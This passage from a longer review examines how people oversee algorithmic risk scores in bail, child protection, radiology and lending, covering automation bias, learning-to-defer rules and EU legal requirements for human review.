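Suppose a judge treats a crime by somebody she released as nine times as bad for her as jailing somebody needlessly. Using the same calculation as the lender, she will release people whose risk is below 1/10. If a recommendation to release makes the crime only four times as bad for her, she will release anyone whose risk is below 1/5. If releasing someone against a recommendation to detain makes it 19 times as bad, she will release only people whose risk is below 1/20. She will therefore release a defendant with a 15%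 risk under the first recommendation and jail him under the second, although her estimate of the risk is the same.

This may help explain why release rates in the mid-Atlantic city fell by almost 14 percentage points at the cut-off where the recommendation changed from release to detention. Defendants just on either side of that cut-off have almost the same risk. Judges may have mistaken it for a real jump in risk, or they may have felt safer following the algorithm. A court that wants to jail fewer people could use this effect, since a recommendation to release gives cautious judges some protection from blame. But a badly placed cut-off can also push judges into worse decisions, even when they know it doesn't mark a real jump in risk.

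### A risk score for child-protection teams

Child-protection agencies in the United States receive about four million reports a year and can't investigate them all. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning and choose about 30% of reports to investigate.

The trial's software gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal to foster care within two years. A score of 1 meant a risk below 0.5%, and a score of 20 meant 48%. The model drew mostly on the family's past dealings with the agency and did not use the new allegation, which the team had just heard read aloud. Workers could look up almost all of this history themselves, but the score summarised it in a few seconds.

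The trial covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports between November 2020 and March 2022. Scores were available for a random half of households, and each household kept its assignment if it was reported again. Teams didn't have to look at the scores, but their notes show that they did in at least 73% of the cases where they could. Grimon and Mills then linked the children to statewide hospital records.

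In the February 2026 version of the paper, children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions involving an injury. Children without scores averaged 0.17 such admissions, so the difference is about 0.03 per child. If the score had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time, so the result is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. An earlier version reported a 29% reduction.

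An index combining six kinds of hospital visit fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six outcomes in advance, but not how to combine them. They also found 60% fewer children in the worst 1% of the index, a comparison they had not planned. All six outcomes improved. In a useful check, children whose scores were temporarily unavailable did no better than those in the group without scores. The evidence favours a real benefit, but its size is uncertain.

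### How the score helped without leading the decision

The teams with scores did not investigate more children, either overall or among those with high scores. They seem to have chosen better within each level of risk. Among children the teams did not investigate, later harm was lower when the team had the score. Among those they did investigate, the share found to have injuries rose from 6% to about 11%. Investigators didn't normally see the score, so they probably didn't find more injuries just by looking harder.

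Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history and let them focus more on the new allegation. The notes support this. Teams with scores more often mentioned siblings and custody, and more often used words that separate past events from new ones. The benefits came almost entirely from complicated cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes or discussed the case for at least 15 minutes.

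A high score alone is also a poor reason to investigate. Of the children with the highest score, 30% had been investigated in the previous year, and another visit might achieve little. A child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse may have a low score, yet state law requires an investigation. Workers always had an important fact that was not included in the score. The agency chose this arrangement deliberately, partly to remind workers that their judgement still mattered.

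Teamwork may also have helped, since each decision had to be unanimous. The trial can't test this properly because every team worked the same way, but racial and other gaps seemed to shrink more when larger teams used the score.

### What the algorithm might have done alone

No group in the trial had its decisions made by the algorithm, because state law didn't allow it. Grimon and Mills estimated the results instead. They took the children whose teams had no score, ranked them by risk and imagined investigating the top 30%, the same share that the workers chose. For 100 children, the two sets of decisions might overlap like this:

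| Workers' decision | Algorithm's decision | Children | How to estimate harm under the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Investigate | 12 | Use the recorded outcome |
| Don't investigate | Don't investigate | 52 | Use the recorded outcome |
| Investigate | Don't investigate | 18 | Assume the child would have been no worse off |
| Don't investigate | Investigate | 18 | Subtract an assumed benefit from the recorded harm |

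The counts are invented, but the last column follows the study. The assumption in the third row favours the algorithm, because some of those 18 children would probably have come to harm without a visit. The researchers tried a range of values for the benefit in the fourth row, because nobody knows how much an investigation helps.

Children did slightly better when workers used the score than under this generous version of the algorithm alone, unless the researchers assumed very large benefits from investigation. But the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, so this comparison doesn't fully support the statement in the paper's abstract that the combination would outperform automation. Workers with the score probably did at least as well as the algorithm would have done alone.

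Grimon and Mills also asked whether the agency should make investigation compulsory above some score, as Pittsburgh has done. When workers could not see the score, they passed over some children rated 20 who later came to serious harm, averaging almost 0.6 standard deviations above the mean on the harm index. When teams could see the score, the corresponding average was only 0.1. A compulsory rule might therefore have helped when the score was hidden, but workers who could see it were already finding most of the children the rule would have caught.

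### Two other child-protection trials

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a trial with 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny received a score alongside the usual records. Unlike the Colorado teams, they did more for the children with the highest scores, who received more services and were placed in foster care more often. Decisions about lower-risk children changed little. Later reports of maltreatment fell.

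That fall is encouraging, but later reports are a weaker measure of safety than hospital visits. A child in foster care no longer lives with the parents whom a teacher or neighbour might have reported, so reports could fall even if the placement did the child no good. In Colorado, hospital visits for harm declined, but the number of new reports did not change detectably. Grimon and Mills found hints that reports from the police fell and reports from schools rose, though chance could explain both.

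An earlier trial by Fitzpatrick and co-authors (2022) tested a similar tool at another agency. Grimon and Mills say that discussions became slightly shorter and investigation rates changed somewhat, but that the trial was too weak to measure what happened to children. The pandemic disrupted it, and it assigned scores to a team for a day instead of to a household permanently. If each team has an even chance of getting scores, a family first discussed without one and then discussed twice more has a 75% chance of a team seeing its score. After a few months, families who started with and without scores have had much the same treatment, so any difference between their outcomes is hard to find.

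### Access to a score and the presence of a reviewer

All three child-protection trials varied whether people could see a score, and a person made the decision in every group. The trials can therefore show that seeing a score improves people's decisions, but not that people decide better than the score alone would, which the premise about human review requires.

| Comparison | Question it answers | Evidence |
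|---|---|---|
| Person with the score and person without it | Does the score help the person? | Grimon and Mills: probably yes. Baron and colleagues: yes, by the number of later reports. Ben-Michael: no detectable effect |
| Person with the score and score alone | Does the person improve on the score? | Angelova and colleagues: no for 90% of judges. Grimon and Mills: perhaps. Ben-Michael: yes, if needless cash bail counts heavily |

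Nobody in these studies randomly removed the reviewer, so every answer in the second row depends on estimates of missing outcomes. An agency could get better evidence without letting software decide alone in dangerous cases. For example, it could randomly require investigations for some high-scoring children whom workers would have left alone, and compare them with similar children who got no visit. This would test overrides of high scores. Testing overrides of low scores would mean withholding visits from children whom workers consider at risk, which few agencies could justify.

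As in lending, people seem to add most when they know something important that the score leaves out. Child-protection workers hear the allegation itself, whereas the mid-Atlantic judges mainly had a report whose most predictive facts the algorithm had already used. The comparison is loose because the two settings also differ in the law, the outcomes and the number of people deciding.

### Racial disparities

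A score can carry over bias from past decisions even if race is not among its inputs. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the example of age. Black defendants in American data tend to be younger than white defendants, so a score that treats youth as a risk will rate Black defendants as riskier on average. Reviewers could correct for this or add biases of their own.

In the mid-Atlantic city, Angelova and colleagues compared release rates for white and non-white defendants with the same underlying risk of misconduct. Most judges produced a larger gap than the algorithm would have, while about a third produced a smaller one. More accurate judges also tended to be fairer, so the less accurate judges were not giving up accuracy for equality. Albright also found that judges' overrides can reinforce existing bias.

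In Dane County, showing the judge the score did not detectably change the error rate for white or non-white defendants. Basing decisions on the score alone would have raised the error rate for non-white defendants, mainly through unnecessary cash bail.

In the Colorado trial, when workers did not see scores, Black children with below-average risk were about 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children at that level. When workers saw scores, the rates were similar. Workers may have overestimated the danger to these Black children until they saw the low scores. But only 170 of the 4,681 children were Black, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children. The size of the change also depended on how the researchers defined race and risk.

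Gaps in harm between Black and other children, Hispanic and non-Hispanic children, girls and boys, and poorer and richer families also appeared to shrink by 50% to 80%, but none of these reductions was statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills later traced to an error in how a statistical command handled their data.

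Their estimates also suggest that an algorithm deciding alone would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than the workers did, with no sign that this would have protected them better. The model relied heavily on agency files, which may be longer for poorer families partly because officials have more contact with them. Workers who could read the new allegation could give the file less weight.

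Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps in Northampton County. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) examines the introduction of a similar tool in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh. According to Grimon and Mills, an earlier version of that study found that racial gaps in the agency's interventions narrowed, but the results for children's welfare were less clear. The study resembles a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the agency could have contributed. Vaithianathan also led the development of the Colorado tool, which followed the Allegheny one.

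## Whether reviewers notice a wrong score

A risk score can be right even when the outcome is bad. If a model accurately gives a group of defendants a 10% risk of rearrest, about one in ten of them will still be rearrested. Court and lending records therefore give only indirect evidence on whether reviewers can spot a model's mistakes. Some researchers have studied cases in which they knew which scores were wrong, either because the software had failed or because they had planted the errors.

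### Two ways to misjudge a score

Appropriate reliance means following a model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Automation bias is one way to fail at this. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) divides it into two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the reviewer misses a problem because the software did not flag it. For example, an analyst might approve an applicant with a forged payslip because the model rated him low risk. In an error of commission, the reviewer acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. An analyst might refuse a good borrower because the model rated him high risk, even though his file shows that the credit bureau has confused him with his brother.

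Unwarranted distrust, or algorithm aversion, is the opposite failure, in which a reviewer rejects sound scores.

An average override rate can't show which failure an institution has. Suppose two analysts each review 1,000 files, and the model's recommendation is wrong in 100 of them:

| | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides of wrong recommendations | 80 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Overrides of right recommendations | 20 of 900 | 90 of 900 |
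| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Errors after review | 40 | 180 |

Analyst B overrides 10% of the model's correct recommendations and 10% of its wrong ones, which is no better than choosing files at random. If the files contained evidence of the model's errors, she is accepting wrong recommendations she could have caught as well as overriding correct ones. Her manager can't tell this from her 10% override rate, and asking her to override more often would probably add errors.

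### A fault in a child-protection score

Allegheny County introduced its child-protection screening tool in August 2016. Hotline staff decide which calls to investigate, and the tool gives each case a score from 1 to 20. If any child scores 18 or more for the risk of removal from home, the case gets a "mandatory" flag, and staff need a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so some of the scores staff saw were wrong. De-Arteaga and her co-authors recalculated the scores and compared them with those staff had seen. Most matched exactly or closely. They studied 11,802 cases from January 2015 to December 2017, leaving out those that staff had to investigate by law.

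Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. When the correct score called for a mandatory flag, staff were about as likely to investigate even if the displayed score was more than 12 points too low. The investigation rate for cases that merited a flag rose from 58% before the tool's launch to 71% afterwards, so staff weren't simply ignoring it.

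Staff did less well with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all flagged cases and 57% of those flagged by mistake. That 57% is still above the overall investigation rate of about 45%, though some of those families may have needed a visit anyway. Below the highest scores, overestimated cases did not clearly differ from correctly scored ones.

The correct score is only an estimate, so De-Arteaga and colleagues also looked at what investigators found. Among investigated cases in the 11 to 15 range, the agency offered services in more than half of those with underestimated scores, but in only 15% of the others. Staff seem to have picked out families who needed help.

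Allegheny's staff may not have realised that any score was wrong. A worker who hears a frightening allegation and looks up the family's history can decide to investigate without asking whether the score of 12 on her screen is accurate. This protects the child just as well as noticing the error would, but it requires information from outside the score. The staff could hear the call and open the original records, which were still correct. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. Nobody knows whether people hired later, who have always had a score in front of them, would do as well.

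### Planted errors in medical images

Radiologists did much worse when researchers planted the errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists each rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

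A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine readers examine 20 brain scans with and without AI. In some of the scans, the software had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Both experiments grouped readers by experience:

| Readers | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | False-alarm brain scans rated clear, without AI | False-alarm brain scans rated clear, with AI |
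|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Very experienced readers resisted false alarms on the brain scans, but each of those percentages comes from only 30 readings. On mammograms, even very experienced readers misread more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong.

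The fall from about 80% to 20% overstates the harm compared with having no AI, because right suggestions helped raise accuracy to 80%. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that also measured accuracy without AI. Wrong AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below that level.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cautions against applying the mammography figures directly to practice because the AI system was simulated. The experimenters also set its error rate at 30%. A bank's analysts might see one wrong recommendation in 50, which would give them less reason to be suspicious than the radiologists had.

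In a later experiment, described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham had ten readers assess 60 cases, first unaided and then, after six weeks, with a commercial AI product. When the software missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed slightly fewer fixations per second on these images, 0.44 instead of 0.47.

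False alarms had the opposite effect. When the software marked something in a healthy breast, the share of cases that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. The low suspicion scores displayed beside the marks may have reassured them. In one healthy case, the software showed three marks with scores of 35%, 35% and 10%, and the number of readers who wrongly reported a problem fell from six to two. When the software failed to mark a problem, readers had nothing to question, and the same might be true of a green light at the lender.

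Automation bias isn't always this strong. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that AI generally improved participants' performance, and that automation bias in its purest form occurred in about 7% of cases. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Experts doing realistic tasks showed weaker bias or none. The mammography results are an exception, although no patient's treatment depended on those radiologists' answers.

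People may also accept advice from other people too readily. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and co-authors in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whichever label it had. So if the lender replaced its model's recommendation with a colleague's first opinion, its analysts might follow that too readily as well.

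Reviewers catch more errors when they can check the model's output against the file. In a trial described in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of the model's responses. They usually caught the fabrications, and cardiologists working with the model made fewer errors overall. One fabrication was a feature that the heart scan's report didn't mention, so a doctor could catch it by reading the report. A loan analyst can't check a risk score this way, because the applicant's file doesn't show whether the true default risk is 9% or 14%.

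### Counting the same evidence twice

Reviewers can also combine a sound prediction badly with what they already know. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested 227 professional radiologists on chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't use. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy by agreement with the average opinion of five specialists.

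The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing a patient's clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. AI predictions that a condition was very unlikely improved the radiologists' accuracy, while predictions near the middle of the probability range reduced it, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

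To explain the pattern, Agarwal and his co-authors estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source:

log(final odds) = b × log(AI evidence) + d × log(own odds)

The AI evidence is the factor by which the AI's prediction should multiply the odds. A radiologist who combined the sources correctly would give a weight of 1 to both the AI evidence (b) and her own view (d), and would count only the evidence that the AI added to her own. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so the radiologists gave the AI far too little weight compared with their own view. They also treated its prediction as independent evidence, even though they and the AI had looked at the same X-ray.

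Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients. A radiologist puts one patient's risk at 20%, and the AI puts it at 40%. On its own, the AI's figure would multiply the starting odds by six, from 1:9 to 2:3. Suppose also that she had already noticed everything in the image that the AI noticed, and had lowered her estimate because of the patient's history. The AI's prediction gives her no new information, so she should stay at 20%. If she treated it as new evidence and gave it full weight, she would raise her estimate to 60%. With the estimated weights, she raises it to about 32%.

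Her reluctance to trust the AI therefore limits the damage from counting the X-ray twice. Telling her to trust it more, without correcting the double counting, could make such cases worse. Loan analysts risk the same mistake if they mark down an applicant for high debts and then again for a poor score that the model based on those debts.

These results are consistent with the mammography ones. In the mammography experiment, a run of correct suggestions gave readers reason to trust the system before the errors began. The chest X-ray experiment measured the average weight radiologists gave to a model's ordinary predictions. Radiologists also varied individually, and 48% of them improved when they had the AI.

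### Explanations and displayed confidence

On average, explanations have added little to the accuracy of people using AI advice. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled 11 comparisons between people who received AI advice with explanations and people who received the advice alone. Explanations improved accuracy by 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.30. The expected effect in a new study ranged from −0.59 to 0.74, so an explanation could improve accuracy considerably in one setting and reduce it in another.

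*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that language models helped less-experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases, but biased answers greatly reduced the gain, and adding the model's step-by-step reasoning did not restore it. The field experiments with loan officers gave more encouraging results, at least when officers also had enough information to check the reasons they were given.

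Allegheny's tool displayed no reasons for its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a list of the model's inputs might have exposed the false zeros, or might have led staff to think they didn't need to open the original records.

Reviewers can use a model's displayed confidence to decide which predictions to doubt. Dratsch suggested displaying confidence as a remedy in an interview with RSNA, the radiology society that published the mammography experiment, but that experiment did not test this. In the chest X-ray experiment, everyone who had the AI saw its probabilities, and they still did worse when those probabilities were near the middle. Nobody received the same predictions without probabilities, so the experiment can't show whether displaying the probabilities helped.

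Another option is to hide uncertain predictions. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians and found that it reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives. A lender could lose money this way even while making fewer errors. If hiding uncertain scores prevented 50 wrong refusals but caused ten missed defaults, there would be 40 fewer errors, but at the costs used earlier the lender would gain €25,000 from the refusals and lose €50,000 on the defaults.

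### Judging first and planting errors

If a reviewer records her own view before seeing the score, the score can't influence that first view. Agarwal and colleagues had 35 radiologists assess 50 patients each without AI and then again with it. They found no average gain from the AI across their experiments and no sign that the order of readings affected diagnostic quality. The experiment wasn't designed to test whether recording a view first helps, but it gives no reason to expect a large benefit. An initial judgement is still useful for counting how often reviewers change their minds to follow good and bad advice.

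Planted test cases have a clearer use as a measurement than as a cure. The mammography researchers used them to find out how often people follow wrong suggestions, but didn't measure whether knowing about such tests makes reviewers more careful. At the lender, suppose analysts catch 20 of 50 planted errors, or 40%. The standard error is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 50) ≈ 0.069

so their true detection rate probably lies between 26% and 54%. Five planted files a month would say little about one analyst, but a team of ten would reach 50 in a month.

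The lender should also check how often the same analysts override correct recommendations, or an analyst could pass by rejecting everything. The planted errors should resemble real faults, since a misplaced decimal point is easier to spot than another person's credit record. If errors are much more common in the test than in ordinary work, analysts may become unusually suspicious. Someone must restore the correct score before the decision reaches an applicant.

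### Time, training and feedback

More time might allow reviewers to check more, but the evidence is limited. *Stuck on Suggestions* compared pathology assessments with and without time pressure. Automation bias was not more frequent under time pressure, though there may have been too few cases to detect a change. Time pressure did seem to make people follow wrong suggestions more closely.

The effort needed to correct a mistake may matter as much as the time available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and people who viewed AI favourably also corrected fewer. A lender that requires a written reason for overriding a score but not for agreeing with it also makes correction more work. It could instead ask for a one-sentence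 reason in both cases.

Agarwal and colleagues gave every radiologist written instructions, a video about the AI, 50 example cases and a comprehension test, but the radiologists still combined the information badly. The study had no untrained group, so the training may have helped. A warning may not be enough either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an experiment in which clinicians followed wrong advice about chest X-rays even after hearing that the system was unreliable.

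Training might help more if it taught reviewers about their own ability. Martin (2026), cited by Agarwal and colleagues, found that radiologists who better understood how accurate they were gained more from AI. This is only an association, but it suggests that analysts might benefit from seeing how their past judgements turned out.

Giving feedback to a model can make reviewers trust it less. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), some participants corrected the boxes that software had drawn around objects in pictures. They trusted the software less and thought it less accurate than participants who only marked its answers right or wrong. Everyone in that experiment thought the software was getting worse, although its accuracy never changed. Making corrections had no such effect when the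 task was to choose the words that best indicated a text's topic, which is partly a matter of opinion.

A lender that asks analysts to correct its model should therefore also tell them the model's overall error rate, because people who spend all day reviewing mistakes may conclude that the model is usually wrong. No one has tested whether this would prevent the distrust. In the chest X-ray experiment, offering some radiologists a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

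### What European law expects of a reviewer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under a separate article, institutions that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act classifies systems that assess an individual's creditworthiness as high-risk, but not those that detect financial fraud.

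These duties were due to apply to credit scoring from August 2026, but the Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed them (National Law Review). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses on the Act's own list, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

Article 14 names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. The chest X-ray experiment suggests awareness alone won't prevent it. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a bank could give its analysts every power it lists without knowing whether they ever use those powers correctly.

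Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection regulation, restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It allows exceptions when a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed to it. When an institution relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side of the case and contest the result.

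In the Schufa case, decided in December 2023, a bank had refused a woman a loan after the credit bureau supplied a poor score. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it. Otherwise the bureau could have said that it made no decision, and the bank could have said that its own decision wasn't automated.

The ruling leaves lenders with the difficult question of how to prove that their analysts think for themselves. A high override rate isn't enough, because Analyst B, whose overrides were no better than random, would appear as independent as Analyst A. A low rate doesn't prove rubber-stamping either, since a careful analyst has few good reasons to disagree with an accurate model. Records of what the analyst checked, and tests with planted errors, would be better evidence.

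### Oversight as false reassurance

Some critics think that laws like these rely too much on the reviewer. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policy documents from around the world. These were 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of official guidance and ten documents about two controversial types of American risk tool, one of which was Allegheny's. Canada, for example, required a person to make the final decision when federal agencies used high-risk systems.

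Green found two flaws in policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. First, most research suggests that people can't reliably do this oversight. Second, because the policies rely on it anyway, a government can justify using a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person supervising it, then blame that person when something goes wrong.

He proposes that an agency first explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and include evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The agency would then have to let the public review this justification and get democratic approval before using the algorithm.

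The evidence from Allegheny is more favourable to reviewers than Green's general conclusion, since staff there protected some children from false low scores. But they had the original records, the phone call and experience of working without a score. A policy that requires only a person's signature guarantees none of these. Green's demand for evidence about the particular arrangement makes sense however well reviewers do in general.

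Wilson and colleagues call the misleading use of "human in the loop" "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. They argue that laws encourage it when they apply only to fully automated decisions, because a company can avoid them by giving a person a vague role. The Schufa ruling weakens that incentive in credit scoring, though somebody still has to bring a complaint and show how strongly the lender relied on the score. Wilson and colleagues advise anyone who sees the phrase to ask what effect the person has on decisions and what evidence shows it.

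### Review for reasons other than accuracy

Accuracy is only one reason to have a reviewer. Green himself makes a case for human discretion in government. Public policies have conflicting aims, and fixed rules can't anticipate every situation. Decisions that involve ethical judgement may also require someone to consider the individual's circumstances. People often regard algorithmic decisions as less fair than human ones, and find it dehumanising when an algorithm evaluates them. If they aren't told how a decision was made, they can't inspect or challenge it.

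An accuracy trial can miss most of the value of an appeals desk. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 30 of its 10,000 monthly applicants because the credit bureau has mixed up their records. An appeals desk that corrected all these mistakes would raise the share of correct decisions by only 0.3 percentage points, which many trials couldn't detect. But 30 people would get a loan, and anyone else who appealed would have had a chance to show that their file was wrong.

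The appeals desk can do little for applicants unless it has the power to change decisions. Similarly, an analyst can reasonably be held accountable for a refusal if she had the time, information and authority to decide otherwise. If she had to clear 200 files a day based on a red, amber or green rating, her signature mainly protects the people who designed the process from blame.

These purposes also don't require a person to review every score before the decision. Someone could hear appeals afterward, as long as applicants know they can appeal and the delay does them no serious harm. That would suit credit card applications better than bail decisions, where the defendant might have to wait in jail. A lender can measure how well this works by tracking how many refused applicants learn the reason, how many appeal, how long they wait and how often the reviewer changes the result.

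## Choosing which cases people review

The hypothetical lender's analysts see only the yellow-light files, about a tenth of its applications. Researchers call this deferral, meaning that the model decides most cases and passes the rest to a person by a stated rule. Active learning also selects cases for people, but it uses their answers as labels, while deferral uses them as the decisions. Which files the rule sends can determine whether the analysts reduce errors or add to them.

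### The reject option

The oldest rule is to send people the cases where the model's prediction is least certain. C. K. Chow analysed this "reject option" in 1970, examining how far a classifier's error rate falls as it leaves more cases unclassified. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes the usual form, which assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong prediction and a fixed loss c to passing a case on. The model should then decide a case only when its most likely answer has a probability of at least 1 − c, which is 80% if c is 0.2.

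The lender's two errors have different costs, so it has to work in euros. Compared with a perfect decision, approving an applicant with default risk p loses 5,000p on average, and refusing loses 500(1 − p). The model takes the cheaper option. Suppose that handing a file to an analyst costs €300 on average, made up of €50 for her time and €250 for the mistakes she will make. The lender should then defer when both of the model's options would cost more than that:

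5,000p > 300 and 500(1 − p) > 300

This holds for risks between 6% and 40%. The lender approves everyone below 6%, refuses everyone above 40% and sends the rest to analysts, so two thresholds replace the single one at 9.1%. The range sent to analysts extends much further above 9.1% than below it because refusals remain doubtful even at much higher risks. At a risk of 20%, four out of five refused applicants would have repaid.

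The width of the zone depends on how much the analyst costs. If she cost more than about €455 a file, there would be no zone, because the model's expected loss on a file never exceeds that amount, and the lender should let the model decide every case.

### When the reviewer may do worse

Using a fixed cost of €300 assumes that the analyst is equally good at every kind of file. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) dropped that assumption and called their approach "learning to defer". They proved that the reject option is the special case of learning to defer in which the reviewer's expected loss is the same for every file.

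One of their examples is a model that detects melanoma but often gets the unpigmented kind wrong. A reject option would pass those patients to a doctor. If the doctor is even less accurate with unpigmented melanoma, the model should decide in spite of its uncertainty. The general rule is to defer when

reviewer's expected loss + cost of review < model's expected loss

At the lender, this rule could separate applicants with the same score:

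| Applicant | Default risk | Model's expected loss | Analyst's expected loss, plus €50 | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a lawsuit that a phone call could explain | 12% | €440 | €200 | Analyst |
| Has long, complicated business accounts | 12% | €440 | €490 | Model |
| Works for a local firm the analyst knows well | 4% | €200 | €130 | Analyst |

Under the two thresholds, the analyst would have reviewed the first two files and the model would have decided the third. In the simplest version that Madras and his co-authors tried, developers keep an existing model and fit two thresholds to its scores. That version can't distinguish between the first two applicants. A more flexible version also uses the recorded features to decide whether to defer.

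### Do hard cases belong to people?

A common rule is to give easy cases to software and hard ones to people. Suppose a lender's staff can review 500 of its 10,000 monthly applications, and the lender sends them the 500 the model is least certain about. Suppose also that the model would get 40% of these wrong.

| Who decides the 500 files | Errors | Change |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 200 | |
| Reviewers who err in 30% of them | 150 | 50 fewer |
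| Reviewers who err in 45% of them | 225 | 25 more |

The maxim works for the first team but not for the second. A file with an uncertain score is hard for the model, but it may be just as hard for a person, as complex car loans were for human underwriters.

The second team might still be useful elsewhere. Suppose that in another 500 files, the credit bureau may have confused relatives who share a name. The model is fairly confident about these files and gets 10% of them wrong, or 50. The team's reviewers look up the original records and get only 4% wrong, or 20. Having the team review these files would remove 30 errors, while having it review the uncertain files would add 25, a difference of 55 errors for the same number of reviews.

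The review also has to save more than it costs. At €50 a file, 500 reviews cost €25,000. The better team removes 50 errors, so its work saves money only if those errors would have cost more than €500 each on average. A missed default costs €5,000 and a wrong refusal costs €500, so the team would break even if all 50 errors were wrong refusals and save money if any were missed defaults.

### Training a deferral rule

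To apply the rule, the lender has to estimate how often a reviewer will be right about a file she hasn't seen. It needs past cases with three things on record: the features, the outcome and the reviewer's decision. Developers can then work in three steps:

1. Fit a risk model to the features and outcomes.
2. Fit a second model that predicts, from the features, whether the reviewer will be right.
3. For each new file, compare the two expected losses, add the cost of review and defer if the reviewer comes out cheaper.

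Mozannar and Sontag trained both parts together instead. Their model treats "defer" as one more possible answer, beside "repay" and "default" in the lender's case. Training reduces this penalty for each past case:

−log(probability given to the correct answer) − log(probability given to "defer")

The second term counts only if the expert was right, so a model with limited capacity can concentrate on cases that experts get wrong. This benefit was large when data were scarce. In a test with 2,000 training pictures and a simulated expert who could recognise five of ten kinds of object, joint training reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for two separate models.

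*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) argues against joint training for practical use because it produces a model that is weakest on the cases it normally passes to analysts. If several analysts are ill, the model has to decide those cases anyway. For a lender with a small team, this weakness probably outweighs the gain in accuracy from joint training, especially if the lender has plenty of training data.

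Records of reviewers' decisions are usually the scarcest training data. Mozannar and Sontag tested a way to work with fewer of them, using 5,000 pictures with a simulated expert's answers and 50,000 without. They trained a model to predict the expert's mistakes, then used its predictions for the pictures the expert hadn't answered. The combined system got 96.3% of the test pictures right, about one percentage point more than the simulated expert alone.

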